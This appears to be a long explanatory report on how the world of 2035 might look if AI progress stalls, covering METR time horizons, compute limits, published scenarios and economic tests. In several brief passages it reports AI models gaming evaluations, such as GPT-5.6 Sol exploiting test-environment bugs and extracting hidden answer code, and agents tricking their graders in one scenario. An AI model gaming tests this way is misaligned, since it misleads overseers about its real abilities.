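# The world in 2035 if AI progress stalls: work, robots, growth and the odds

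## The terms of the question and where AI stands in late 2026

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that otherwise requires human thought. The best AI systems have improved quickly since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and much planning for the 2030s assumes they will keep improving, though they might not. A capability stall would be a lasting halt, or near halt, in the improvement of the best systems. Slow progress would be continued improvement at well below the pace of 2024 to 2026. In either case, people in 2035 might still earn wages in an economy much like today's, but with more AI.

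### Models, agents and compute

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers make one by adjusting billions of its numbers until it is good at predicting what comes next in a vast body of writing. They then train it further, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for solving problems whose answers a computer can check. This method has driven recent gains in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new direction for research (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

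An AI agent is a language model that takes actions as well as answering questions. Software called a scaffold gives the model tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and runs it in a loop. The model proposes a step, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step.

Training compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into making a model, has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010 for the leading models, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the policy research organisation RAND. Language models drafted most of the review's text and its human authors checked it, so it is more useful as a guide to the debate than as evidence in its own right. Each doubling of compute removes about the same fraction of a model's remaining prediction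 error, so steady gains from this source need compute that keeps multiplying.

### Measuring ability by the length of a task

Fixed tests become less useful as AI models improve. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 44 percent in 2020. By 2024 several models scored over 86 percent, compared with roughly 90 percent for human experts. Researchers call such a test saturated because scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes a good model from a better one.

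The time horizon is meant to be a longer-lasting yardstick. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in 2025. METR pays skilled professionals to do a large set of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long each task takes them. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The curve can be written as p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k), where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for a task, k sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, p is one half, so METR would expect a model with a two-hour horizon to succeed half the time at tasks that take a person two hours.

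The number measures how hard a task is, but people often mistake it for how long the agent runs. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a person's full day of work. The human comparison is someone new to the project, such as a recent hire or a freelancer, and an experienced employee would be quicker. The tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can grade. METR also expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by orders of magnitude.

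### From 2024 to December 2026

AI has improved rapidly on this measure. GPT-4, released by OpenAI in March 2023, could complete tasks that take a programmer about 4 minutes. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and its GPT-5 reached three hours in August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached twelve hours in February 2026. Lee (2026) gives these figures in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* but points out that the last is very uncertain, with METR's margin of error running from 5 to 66 hours.

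After that, the measurements became less reliable. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of 16 hours or more, but only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any other public model it had run on the same setup, in one case extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon was 11 hours or more than 270, depending on how the evaluators counted those runs, and METR endorsed neither figure.

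METR's staff responded with longer and more open-ended tasks, and published the results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, among them OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Faisal took both figures from the news site The Information, so they deserve some caution, but they fit the doubling time of about four months that people had already read off METR's chart. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, had found a doubling every seven months since 2019. That is a little over threefold growth a year, compared with tenfold at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

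The same update contains the best argument against reading too much into the chart. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks call for judgment, and nobody can check the answers automatically.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an account of the company's own research work, supports this. It estimates that agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 percent. The task length at which agents succeed half the time is therefore a few hours at most in OpenAI's real work, compared with a working week on METR's tasks. The technology writer Ramez Naam bases his argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* on this gap, which he says is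 widening. He seems to be right that agents currently handle shorter tasks in real work, so the picture of an AI employee working alone for a week appears to be mistaken. But the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, which does not suggest that progress is stalling.

Broader measures also show rapid progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4 led the index for about a year. After another model overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead changed 17 times and the typical leader lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. METR examined the company's research for eleven weeks and reported in November 2026 that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before,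 with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also concluded, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that AI caused most of the speed-up, mainly by assisting human researchers.

A stall would therefore break with the recent trend. If the horizon is 40 hours now, it would reach a full working year, about 2,000 hours, in the summer of 2028 at the current doubling time, or in early 2030 at the older, slower pace of one doubling every seven months. The stall could come before or after those dates.

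Many technologies follow an S-curve, with growth that looks exponential at first and later levels off. METR does not fit an S-curve to its data, because it has seen no slowing and because the early part of such a curve looks so much like an exponential that tiny differences in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. The lack of a slowdown so far is therefore compatible with either a near or a distant ceiling.

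The starting point is clear from the record. If progress stopped in December 2026, firms would keep the systems they have, which are far stronger than those that most economic studies from 2024 and 2025 are based on. A stall that began in 2029 would start from even stronger systems.

### The economic terms

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year, and GDP growth is its yearly rise after inflation. US GDP has recently grown between 2 and 3 percent in a normal year. An economy growing at 2.5 percent a year doubles in about 28 years.

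Output can grow because people work more, because they have more equipment, or because they get more out of both. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth measures the third, and economists calculate it as a remainder. Suppose output grows by 2.2 percent while capital grows by 3 percent and labour by 0.6 percent. Capital typically earns about a third of income, so it accounts for 1 point of the growth. Labour earns the other two thirds, so it accounts for 0.4. The remaining 0.8 is TFP growth. Actual US TFP growth has averaged somewhat under 1 percent a year since the mid-2000s. If AI makes the economy more efficient on a large scale, TFP growth should rise.

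The labour force participation rate is the share of the adult population that has a job or is looking for one. In the United States it was a little over 62 percent in 2025. The rest includes retired people and students, so the rate falls gradually as a population ages, with or without automation.

Takeoff means a self-reinforcing acceleration, but writers apply the word to two different things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies it to AI capabilities and defines its speed by how long AI takes to get from human level to far beyond it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano applies it to the economy. In his *slow* takeoff, economic output doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, so even a slow takeoff would be faster than any growth a large economy has sustained.

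Diffusion, the spread of an existing technology through firms, jobs and households, can lag far behind invention. Sarma and colleagues note that the productivity gains from electricity in American manufacturing came two to four decades after its first adoption. So a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

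### Who expects what

Much of the argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which most writers define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Sarma and colleagues sort expert opinion on AGI into three camps, though the labels are rough.

Several leaders of AI laboratories and some outside forecasters expect AI progress to accelerate. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. In January 2026 he predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one or two years. He describes a loop in which AI that is good at coding and research helps produce its own successor. METR's findings at Anthropic give this some support, though human researchers still direct the work there. The forecasts may be biased, because the companies making the boldest ones are also raising and spending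 the money. Amodei expects rapid progress but has publicly called for a voluntary slowdown.

Other researchers doubt that present methods will lead to general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that language models lack a model of the physical world and cannot properly plan. He wants systems that learn from observation instead of from predicting text. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is even more doubtful about the whole approach. If they are right, progress will stall if present methods reach their limits before new ones are ready. But LeCun has also said that human-level AI might take "several years if not a decade", with a real chance that it takes much longer, so his position does not rule out a breakthrough before 2035.

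The third camp accepts that AI may become very capable but expects its economic effects to come gradually. Many economists hold this view, and so do some computer scientists, notably Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology". They cite regulation, liability and the time it takes to reorganise firms. Their opponents answer that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. This argument is weaker than it looks, because signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller step than rebuilding a company around one. Opponents also argue that a sufficiently able AI could help firms adopt it, which is harder to dismiss because nobody has yet seen such a system at work.

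If this gradualist view is right, the economy of 2035 will look familiar even without a stall in AI progress. But people may not live by wages even if the economic order survives. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe a family of views in which AI takes over many human tasks without overturning that order. In the most extreme of these views, people take part in the economy only as owners of capital and as consumers.

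More technical knowledge may not lead the camps to agree. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the dispute is largely about how technology develops over history. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for instance, accepts that each technology levels off but believes a steeper curve always follows, so progress as a whole never slows. Looking at the same plateau in language models, someone who shares that belief will see a short gap between methods, while someone who does not may see the end of the boom.

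### Why 2035

The year 2035 is convenient because many separate projections and forecasts end near it. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment in each occupation ten years ahead, so its recent projections run to the mid-2030s. Several economic studies estimate what AI will add to growth over roughly the same decade, and one large forecasting tournament includes questions about work and output that run to about 2035. Most of the people who will be working in 2035 are already adults, and a stall that began in the late 2020s would have had time to show in wages and output.

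## What counts as a stall, and what counts as an ordinary economy

Someone who predicts that AI will disappoint by 2035 could mean any of four things. The best systems might stop improving. They might improve slowly. They might improve quickly while firms and households adopt them slowly. Or firms might use them everywhere while the economy grows at its usual pace. People often confuse these claims, although evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

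### Four separate claims

A capability stall concerns only the best systems. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) compare it to the speed of passenger aircraft in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Aircraft speeds rose quickly from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag climbs steeply near the speed of sound. The number of air passengers has still grown more than tenfold since 1970.

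They compare slow progress to the search for antibiotics. Researchers found many new ones between the 1940s and the 1960s and fewer afterwards, once they had made the easy discoveries. Over nine years, the exact rate of slow progress matters a great deal. METR's time horizon now stands at about 40 hours. If it doubled once a year, instead of every four months or so, it would still grow about 500-fold by the end of 2035, to roughly ten working years. If it doubled every three years, it would reach about two working months. Both rates count as slow progress, but only the second resembles a stall.

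Slow diffusion means that people are slow to adopt AI, whether or not the technology is still improving. According to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years of their release. Medical systems that match doctors in research often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration and training. If a hospital's AI tools don't change between 2031 and 2035, the technology may have stalled, or the hospital may be waiting for permission to use something much better.

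AI can be widely used while growth stays modest. Suppose AI cuts by a quarter the cost of tasks that make up a tenth of the economy. Output then rises by roughly 2.5 percent. Spread over ten years, that adds about a quarter of a percentage point a year to growth, which is hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations.

Two scenarios in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) illustrate how similar AI systems could have different effects on jobs. Slow Burn and Open Frontier have nearly identical AI systems in 2030, and both receive the lowest of five capability scores. In Slow Burn, firms give the systems little autonomy and job losses stay small. In Open Frontier, freely downloadable models nearly catch up with the best proprietary ones, more firms adopt AI, and considerably more people lose their jobs. These outcomes are the office's assumptions, not findings, but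 they are coherent, so a forecast of slow AI progress is not enough to predict job losses.

### A working test for an ordinary economy

From here on, the US economy of 2035 counts as ordinary if it meets three conditions:

- GDP, after inflation, has grown by at most about 4 percent a year between 2030 and 2035. The formula is (GDP in 2035 / GDP in 2030)^(1/5) − 1.
- Unemployment has averaged less than 10 percent in each of those years.
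- Most adults of working age live by wages, either their own or those of someone in their household.

The growth condition covers five years because growth in a single year can be misleading. The US economy grew by about 6 percent in 2021, mostly because it had shrunk the year before.

The 4 percent limit needs more defence because the United States has exceeded it. Growth averaged slightly over 4 percent a year in the late 1990s and nearly 6 percent in the early 1960s. But employment was then rising by about 2 percent a year, and the labour force of the early 2030s will probably grow by half a percent or less. Growth of 4 percent would therefore require output per worker to rise by about 3.5 percent a year, compared with a little over 2 percent during the internet boom of the late 1990s.

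An economy growing at 4 percent a year is therefore a borderline case, and one growing at 5 percent fails the test. At 5 percent, an economy doubles in 14 years instead of 28. Most people would probably welcome that, and most would still have jobs, but the economy would not be much like today's. Growth would still be far slower than in even Christiano's slow takeoff, so an economy can fail the test without having taken off.

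The unemployment limit is just above the highest annual averages since the official series began in 1948, which were 9.7 percent in 1982 and 9.6 percent in 2010. A recession as bad as the one after the 2008 financial crisis would stay within the limit, which seems right, since ordinary economies have recessions. Growth has no lower limit for the same reason, and a slump deep enough to change how most people live would show up in unemployment anyway.

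The wage condition is useful because the unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, so it falls when they give up. A country where machines did nearly everything and citizens lived on dividends could have an unemployment rate of 3 percent and still fail the wage condition. A basic income alone would not make a country fail. At $1,000 a month, it would give an adult $12,000 a year, while the median US household income was $80,610 in 2023, so most families would still depend on their pay.

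The test does not measure inequality or the quality of jobs. A bookkeeper who loses her job and takes a worse one at half the salary still lives by wages. An ordinary economy could therefore be bad for many people.

### Stall or no stall, ordinary or not

A stall and an ordinary economy can each occur without the other, so there are four combinations. The worlds in this table are invented examples that fit the definitions.

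| | Ordinary economy | Not an ordinary economy |
|---|---|---|
| Capability stall | The best systems stop improving in 2029, and firms spend six years fitting them into their work. GDP grows 2.3 percent a year and unemployment is 5 percent. | Models stop improving in 2030 and investors abandon half-built data centres. Lenders fail, other firms cannot borrow, and unemployment averages 11 percent in 2032. |
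| No stall | AI improves every year, but hospitals, courts and small firms adopt it slowly. GDP grows 2.5 percent a year and most people keep their jobs. | By 2032 AI does most office work. GDP grows 8 percent a year, and fewer than half of working-age adults live by wages. |

Slow progress belongs in the bottom row, although a very slow version would be hard to tell from a stall.

The crash in the top right would have to be severe. The best models stop improving, so the revenue that investors expected from the next generation doesn't arrive. Companies cancel data centres, and their suppliers and lenders lose money. For the economy to fail the test, the damage must then spread through the banks and push unemployment above its highest level since 1948. After the dot-com crash of 2000, unemployment peaked at a little over 6 percent.

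The ordinary economy could also end without a crash if the stall came late enough. If, for example, AI systems stopped improving in 2031 but could already do most office work cheaply and reliably, firms could keep replacing staff with them for years. A stall protects wages only if the systems that exist when it begins still need a great many people to work with them.

### What the published scenarios describe

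Several organisations have written scenarios of slow or stalled AI, nearly all for 2030. They differ in how far AI advances and in which parts of life they cover.

Hobbs and colleagues based their scenarios on evidence up to October 2025, expert interviews and extrapolated trends, and gave no probabilities. In Progress Stalls, the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. The length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubles only once from its 2025 level, to four hours for software and three minutes for controlling a simulated robot arm. In Progress Slows, it keeps doubling but at a slower pace, reaching two days for software and one hour for the robot arm. On the OECD's five-point scale, where 5 is roughly human level, language ability rises from 3 to 4 in Progress Slows, while both robotics scores stay at 2. Bengio and colleagues use shortened versions of the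 same scenarios in the International AI Safety Report.

In Slow Burn, a more advanced world, progress slows only after 2028, because computing power and good data on specialised work are lacking. By then AI writes nearly all code and beats experts wherever a computer can check the answer, while skilled people remain better at strategy, negotiation and open-ended problems. The Government Office for Science explains that its lowest capability score still means systems substantially better than those of 2026, so Slow Burn counts as slow progress rather than a stall.

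*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a set of scenarios from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, includes one called The Plateau. In it, AI companies run out of good training text, their agents learn to trick the software that grades them, and investment dries up. In 2027 the leading company gambles on a training run with five times the compute of any earlier public model. The scenario has two endings, and only the first, A Bright Winter, is a stall. In that ending the run disappoints, AI shares plunge and the industry turns to small, cheap products. In the other, Decentralised Mayhem, the run succeeds, and freely downloadable agents soon lead to a wave of hacking.

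*The Plateau*, by Özcan and colleagues, predicted that progress would flatten by late 2026, but METR's measurements rose faster than before. It was right that coding agents would become routine and that models would cheat their graders, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol, but the cheating did not stop progress.

The last scenario comes from a survey about AI and the US economy that Karger and colleagues published in March 2026. They sought 150 economists, divided equally among specialists in AI, specialists in growth and technology, and well-known figures such as Nobel laureates. They also questioned 27 people from AI companies, 24 AI policy researchers at think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The industry group is small, given that the team began with roughly 2,200 names at AI companies, including some duplicates. The answers seem to date from between late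 October 2025 and March 2026. In late October the team took the ranking of economics departments that it used for recruitment, and it asked respondents to forecast the unemployment rate for March.

Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. They then imagined a panel of experts at the end of 2030 choosing the description that best matched the world, and gave the probability that each would be the most common choice. They were to consider what AI could do, regardless of how widely people used it. An ability counted only if a system had it reliably and cost no more than a human professional would earn in the same time.

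In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews on almost any topic as well as a good PhD student but rarely solves a hard problem in a new way, so scientific breakthroughs still come from people. It can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and it can resolve most customer complaints. It writes respectable short stories and three-minute songs as good as a major label's, but its novels need heavy rewriting. At home, it does well-defined tasks of up to an hour as well as a competent human assistant, and it can plan and book a week's family holiday.

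Machines in the physical world do less. No car has reached Level 5, which means driving anywhere a typical human driver could. Household robots can make coffee and load and unload a dishwasher in some modern homes, but they are slower than most people and need consistent surroundings and occasional help. Factory robots do precise, repetitive work such as handling silicon wafers.

| | Capability | Reliability | Robots | Adoption | Jobs |
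|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Close to 2025; four-hour software tasks | Frequent errors; people prompt and review | Simple tasks in tightly controlled places | Existing abilities keep spreading | Not described |
| Progress Slows | Software tasks of about two days | Fewer errors; people check important steps | Harder tasks, still mostly in warehouses and laboratories | Useful assistants; spread not described | Not described |
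| Slow Burn | Beats experts where answers are checkable | Better than 2026; people step in at times | Repetitive factory work | Wide use, little autonomy | Losses mainly in junior and routine roles |
| The Plateau | Strong at coding and mathematics; weak at long tasks | Basic errors; agents trick their graders | Not described | Steady but takes years | Little detail; AI assists more than it replaces |
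| Survey's slow scenario | Half of eight-hour freelance software jobs | Built into the definition | Coffee and dishwashers in some homes | Left out on purpose | Left out on purpose |

The scenarios that cover robots largely agree that robots will still need controlled surroundings in 2030, with the survey's kitchen robot the biggest exception. The scenarios differ much more on digital work, where AI is far more capable in Slow Burn than in Progress Stalls.

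Only Slow Burn describes employment in much detail. In that scenario, displaced workers often take large pay cuts, and many who keep their jobs manage several AI agents. The other scenarios barely cover employment, so they offer little support for the idea that slow AI means few job losses.

Both crash scenarios are mild by the working test. In Slow Burn, a market correction in 2028 tightens credit, reduces business investment and causes many start-ups to fail, but it doesn't cause a recession in the UK. In A Bright Winter, investors cautiously return during 2028, much as they did after the dot-com crash.

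### Late 2026 against the scenarios for 2030

In software, AI has already surpassed the Progress Stalls scenario, in which Hobbs and colleagues allowed for four-hour tasks in mid-2030. METR's current figure is about ten times as long.

The comparison with Progress Slows is closer, and it depends on whether the scenario's "two days" means 16 working hours or 48 clock hours. The 48-hour reading fits the paper's other numbers better. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, and doubling that every seven months gives about 700 hours by mid-2030. For the scenario in which progress continues at its old pace, Hobbs and colleagues give 24 days, which is 576 hours if a day has 24 hours but only 192 if it has eight. If "two days" means 48 hours, the systems of late 2026 are just short of the slow scenario's level for mid-2030, with three and a half years to go. If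 it means 16 hours, they have already passed that level.

They have probably passed the software part of the survey's slow scenario too, though reliability leaves some doubt. A system that can be trusted with half of all eight-hour jobs is more useful than one with an even chance of completing any given job, because someone has to check all of the second system's work. METR's time horizon measures something closer to the second kind of reliability. OpenAI's agents also still cannot finish most of the company's own tasks of similar length unaided. But freelance jobs resemble METR's tasks more than they resemble OpenAI's internal work, because in both cases the worker is new to the project.

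The research part of the slow scenario still fits reasonably well, given how poorly models did when METR asked them to design evaluations.

There is no good reason yet to think that robots have advanced beyond any of these slow scenarios. METR's tasks all take place on computers, so the jump in 2026 is not evidence about machines that handle objects. Driverless taxis operate in limited areas, which alone keeps them below Level 5. In June 2026 the Government Office for Science still expected that, if progress was slow, robots in 2030 would do repetitive work in controlled settings.

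This split makes the survey harder to interpret. In 2030, an expert who cares mostly about software might call progress moderate, while one who cares about robots calls the same progress slow. A forecaster who gives slow progress a high probability may therefore be predicting only that robots will disappoint, not that AI will stall.

A fixed level of ability makes a poor definition of a stall, because AI could stop improving tomorrow and the world would still never match the Progress Stalls scenario. It is better to measure a stall from the date it begins. As a rule of thumb, the best systems have stalled if their time horizon, or a similar measure, doubles no more than once in three years, compared with about nine times at the recent pace.

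Suppose that in 2035 AI systems prove new theorems every month while the US economy grows by 2 percent a year. AI has stalled at a high level if the systems of 2030 could have proved the same theorems; otherwise it is still improving and the gains are not reaching GDP. The growth figure does not help to distinguish the two cases, because slow diffusion of improving AI could produce it just as easily as a stall.

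If prices kept falling during a stall, AI could take over work for which it had been too expensive. Hobbs and colleagues note that the cost of matching GPT-3.5 on a test of language understanding fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024. The survey would treat this kind of change as a new capability, since it counts an ability only once it is affordable. This report treats it as diffusion, even though people could lose their jobs, because the best systems could already do the work.

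### One possible 2035

Imagine that the best systems stop improving in 2029, well short of general AI. In 2035 a regional insurer has 70 claims handlers, down from 100 in 2026. AI agents read the repair estimates and police reports and draft a decision on each claim. A handler checks the doubtful ones, talks to upset customers and signs the decisions, because the company is liable for mistakes. The insurer made few people redundant, but for years it hired almost no beginners, and it now struggles to find experienced staff.

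The local hospital employs as many nurses as before, but they spend less time on notes. Software that reads scans is routine, though it took a long time to be approved. Robots move most of the goods in a nearby warehouse, where the shelves and boxes suit them. A few wealthy households own a robot that loads the dishwasher slowly and sometimes needs help with a pan. Since 2030 the economy has grown by 2.3 percent a year, unemployment is about 5 percent, and most families live on their wages.

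This economy passes the test, but it might not last. In Slow Burn, which looks ahead to 2040, the Government Office for Science expects AI developers to keep searching for new designs that get around the old limits. If they found one after years of little progress, employers and governments might or might not be prepared for it.

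## How AI progress could stall before 2035

AI progress sped up in 2026, so anyone who expects a stall has to explain what would stop it. Computing power could run short. Training methods could yield smaller gains, especially on work that computers can't grade. Investors could pull out, a war could cut off the supply of chips, or laboratories and governments could choose to slow down. The main reason to think that none of this would be enough to stall progress is that AI has begun to speed up AI research.

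### A shortage of computing power

The most common argument for a stall starts from the claim that AI improves because developers keep multiplying compute. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* supports this claim; it attributed about two thirds of a decade's improvement in language models to larger scale. Better algorithms also get more ability out of the same chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that each year developers need only a third to a tenth as much compute as the year before to reach a given level of ability. But researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. In 2024, about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute went into experiments and other training that did not directly shape a public product.

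The argument also depends on larger computing projects taking longer, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives reasons to think they do. A laboratory can rent up to $30 million worth of chips almost at once and buy up to $1 billion worth in about six months. A $3 billion data centre takes a year or two. A project of $10 billion to $30 billion also needs a large power plant and takes two or three years. A $300 billion investment may require new chip factories, which take four or five years.

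Investors also like to see what one generation of AI earns before they pay for the next, so the delays add up. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of delay. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025. At its rate of growth, that would have reached $1 trillion around 2030, but the delays move the date to about 2035.

But xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when a year or two is normal, and Epoch AI concedes that the delays could be half as long as it estimates. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Worldwide, growth in the capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown but cannot yet distinguish it from a lull between generations of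 chips.

AI developers can increase their compute faster than the chip supply grows for a while by taking a larger share of the chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so their share could grow at most fivefold. They can also train each model for longer, which has accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute. But Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, and the leading developers will probably reach that length around 2027. After that, they would need more chips to keep training compute growing at the same pace.

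The last limit is money. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and no company can multiply its spending like that for long. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that, by the same quarter, five of the largest cloud companies would together be investing more than their operations bring in. Further growth would then depend on their savings, lenders and shareholders. But customers want more than they can get, and Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for AI output was growing much faster than supply.

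If funding stopped rising, compute would still grow as chips improve and factories expand, but more slowly. In a rough estimate, romeo, a commenter on the discussion forum LessWrong, puts the growth after 2028 at about 1.55-fold a year, compared with about 3.5-fold before.

### From compute to the time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower compute growth would do to METR's measure. Their model has two equations:

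- Y = F(A × C). Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Algorithms that are twice as efficient do as much good as twice the compute.
- dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ. This gives the speed at which algorithms improve. E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, λ sets how much it helps, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

Because ideas get harder to find, a fixed amount of experimental compute produces slower and slower progress. Algorithms improve at a steady rate only if experimental compute (E) keeps growing, and that rate settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. A chip shortage therefore slows AI progress both by making training runs smaller and by reducing the number of experiments.

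If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the two equations combine into one:

growth of the horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 percent and the algorithms stay the same. Growth rates are measured on a logarithmic scale. The horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the horizon, and the horizon's doubling time rises from 7 months to 14.

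Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share their algorithms and differ mainly in compute. In both families, the horizon rose at a similar rate as compute increased by about four orders of magnitude. The estimate of γ is about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. Two families are limited evidence, and the gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models.

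The model's most contestable assumption is that compute limits research and labour does not. If that is right, a million AI researchers would achieve little, because they would all be waiting for the same chips. The model therefore rules out a software-only takeoff, in which AI improves itself by finding better algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. With human researchers added to the model, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. Adding AI researchers whose abilities grow with each new AI model could change the result much more.

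To project future compute, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, and extended the final year's growth rate beyond 2030. On these assumptions, AI reaches a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the slowdown delays the same milestone by seven years, because AI reaches it later and more of the progress toward it has to happen after growth slows. If the gains from compute level off, even a one-week horizon at 50 percent reliability is delayed by seven years instead of two.

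### The forecast against the data of 2026

These dates already look too late. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026, and a working month is 167 hours. Reaching a one-month horizon from there takes about 3.4 doublings, or about 14 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 24 months if it doubles every seven. That would put a one-month horizon between spring 2027 and spring 2028. Starting from METR's later figure of about 40 hours gives a similar answer.

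For the 2033 date to be right, the horizon's growth would have to slow almost immediately to about one doubling every three years. That would count as a stall under the rule of thumb in the previous section.

The link between compute and progress could still hold even if the date is wrong, since OpenAI's projected compute growth does not slow until about 2028. The speed-up in 2026 is harder to reconcile with that link. OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons both grew a little over threefold a year between 2018 and 2025. Horizons that double every four months grow eightfold a year, so strict proportionality would require compute to grow about eightfold as well. Epoch AI finds that compute spending has grown about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Because chips are getting cheaper, compute has grown somewhat faster than spending, but probably not eightfold a year.

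Something other than compute seems to have sped up progress. Reinforcement learning and AI-assisted research are two possible causes. METR's tasks may also exaggerate the speedup, because recent training methods do best on that kind of work.

### Weaker returns from each method

Progress could also stall with plenty of chips available, if each way of using them stopped paying.

Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, needs good text, and people have written a limited amount of it. One researcher cited by Cunningham and colleagues argues that most apparent progress in algorithms is really progress in data. Developers can filter their text well only once, so that source of improvement would run out. But another study in their review found that most new algorithms help models learn more from the same data. Companies can also pay for new problems to train on, and AI can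 help to write them. So far, models' ability has risen by about the same amount each time compute has grown by a given factor, over many orders of magnitude, though public data on compute since 2024 are poor.

Outsiders know less about reinforcement learning, because companies have published little about how its returns change with scale. One reason to expect diminishing returns is that models could learn less from each unit of compute as tasks get longer. A model gets quick feedback on a five-minute problem, but it may get only a single grade on a month-long project after an enormous amount of computation. Developers can reduce this problem by grading intermediate steps, and the rapid growth of horizons in 2026 suggests that they have not yet reached a limit.

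The third method is inference, which means running a finished model. Developers can let it think for longer or set many copies to work on one problem. METR researchers tested this by having agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model. Human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1 percent gain in speed. Agents found their first improvements much more cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues compare the early improvements to low-hanging fruit.

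The agents' results come from a single run, so they are only weak evidence of exactly where the limit is. A stronger model could also get further. But if models stopped improving, spending more on running them might not help much.

### Work that nobody can grade cheaply

Some of the strongest evidence for a partial stall concerns judgment. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and no computer can check whether a business strategy is good. If skill at checkable work does not carry over to work that requires judgment, AI could become excellent at mathematics and programming but remain mediocre at running a project.

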